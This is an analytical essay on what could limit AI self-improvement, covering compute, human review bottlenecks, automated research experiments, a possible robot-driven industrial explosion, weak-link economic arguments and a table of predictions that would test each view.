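Some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on computing, which has grown even faster than its models' capabilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR is confident that training hardware didn't grow faster than before, so it can't explain the acceleration. But hardware for running agents could still have contributed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If something similar happened at Anthropic, some of the progress that seems to come from better AI researchers may come from having more of them.

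In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described two bottlenecks at the company, neither of them a shortage of chips. The first was human review of code, which engineers were merging at eight times the daily rate of 2024. The second was that staff had far more new ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to think, write and run experiments. METR (2026) uses the same kind of formula for this problem. If code and everything else had equal weight, eight times the code would make research 2.8 times as productive with σ = 1, but only 1.8 times with σ = 0.5.

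OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. It reports median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Taken at face value, these answers mean that the researchers value 30% of their computing power about as much as 40% of their colleagues. Computing power would then be somewhat more valuable than staff at the margin, but not so scarce that nothing else matters.

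Automated research is promising but may still require large experiments, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing, but their method didn't carry over well to full-sized models.

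### Chips, power plants and factories

If software improvements run out or depend on larger experiments, further AI progress needs more hardware, which takes physical work to make. According to Epoch AI, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between starting a project and putting the result to use. Getting permission to build can also cause delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

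Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could overcome this limit through an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines. At first, AI would direct human workers. They estimate that this could double each worker's productivity, triple the productivity of organisations, and double the number of people in manual jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year with current physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might build things even faster.

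AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. It estimates that a fully automated economy would take about a year to produce a second set of all its machines, while physical output now takes decades to double. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it can build more machines but can't build more workers to run them.

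The main objection is that robot production is growing much more slowly than this. Epoch AI finds that it doubles about every three years, averaged across all types. At that rate, output would grow about tenfold in a decade, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year. Output can't rise far above the current trend until new factories open. The supply of precision gears also limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, although the limit should rise as suppliers respond to demand.

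Supporters can reply that present trends come from an economy in which people still do nearly all the work, while their forecast is about what happens once AI can do all the thinking and robots can do all the physical labour. The forecast is therefore hard to refute with today's figures, but the fast doubling can't begin until robots are far more reliable than those that finish just over half their chores in unfamiliar homes. AI may help to make robots more reliable. Anthropic expects that robotics might quickly follow once AI can improve itself.

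### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks that even very capable AI will raise economic growth slowly, because production is a chain of tasks whose weakest links limit output. His example is that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up dramatically only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these links.

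Jones gives the example of unlimited free software. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The formula for experiments gives the same answer with σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.02 for software, since 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, base their forecasts on American economic history. At a given task, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore raised growth mainly by moving more and more tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. In one of the forecasts, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, economic growth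 reaches 13% a year by 2040.

Critics object mainly to the timing. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he expects automation sooner than Jones does. The software example also depends on software staying in its present role. If AI learns to decide which matrix to invert, it removes a weak link. Jones's argument is strong for the next few years, while many tasks still need people, but it can't establish how long those tasks will need them.

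Slow economic growth also wouldn't prove that AI capability was growing slowly. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful in most jobs. The narrow skills could accelerate alone, because a computer can check the results of much programming and mathematics. That acceleration might be short. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast, and then has to find improvements elsewhere.

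### What each view predicts

Forecasts of self-improving AI will soon be testable. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, AI experts gave a 20% chance that effective computing power (hardware and software progress combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a naive extrapolation would put this less than a year away.

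The views about limits lead to different expectations for the years to about 2029.

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research feeds on itself | Models improve faster each year, even at a company whose hardware stays the same | Agents do more of the research, but progress returns to its earlier pace |
| Experiments need scarce hardware | Progress follows the growth of computing power, and better research agents add little | Companies with much less hardware keep up without copying others |
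| Running capacity limits AI | Chip rents stay high, and new chips quickly lead to more finished work | Chips stand idle while people still do most computer-based work |
| AI can't act physically | Software and mathematics advance much faster than construction and medicine, and more robots raise output | Physical projects stay slow where capable robots are plentiful |
| AI needs bodily experience to understand | Models without it stop improving at some desk work, while similar models with it continue | Both kinds of model do equally well |
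| Each system lacks skill | New models finish more whole projects, while extra copies of old ones barely help | Large teams of existing models succeed at most projects where one copy fails |
| People and institutions are too slow | Unreviewed work piles up even as errors become rare | Output jumps within weeks of a more reliable model's release |
| Weak links hold back the economy | Economic growth stays near its usual rate despite much better AI | Growth rises far above its usual rate while people still do many essential tasks |

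Steady progress alone would fit several rows, because AI companies are adding hardware, copies and better models at the same time. To separate some of these causes, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much those tools can raise that limit.

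The American restrictions on chips may provide a rougher test. If Chinese companies keep pace with their American rivals while their computing power grows much more slowly, experiments probably need less computing power than the pessimists think. The comparison will be hard to interpret if the Chinese companies learn from their rivals' models and published research, since they would then benefit from experiments run on their rivals' chips.
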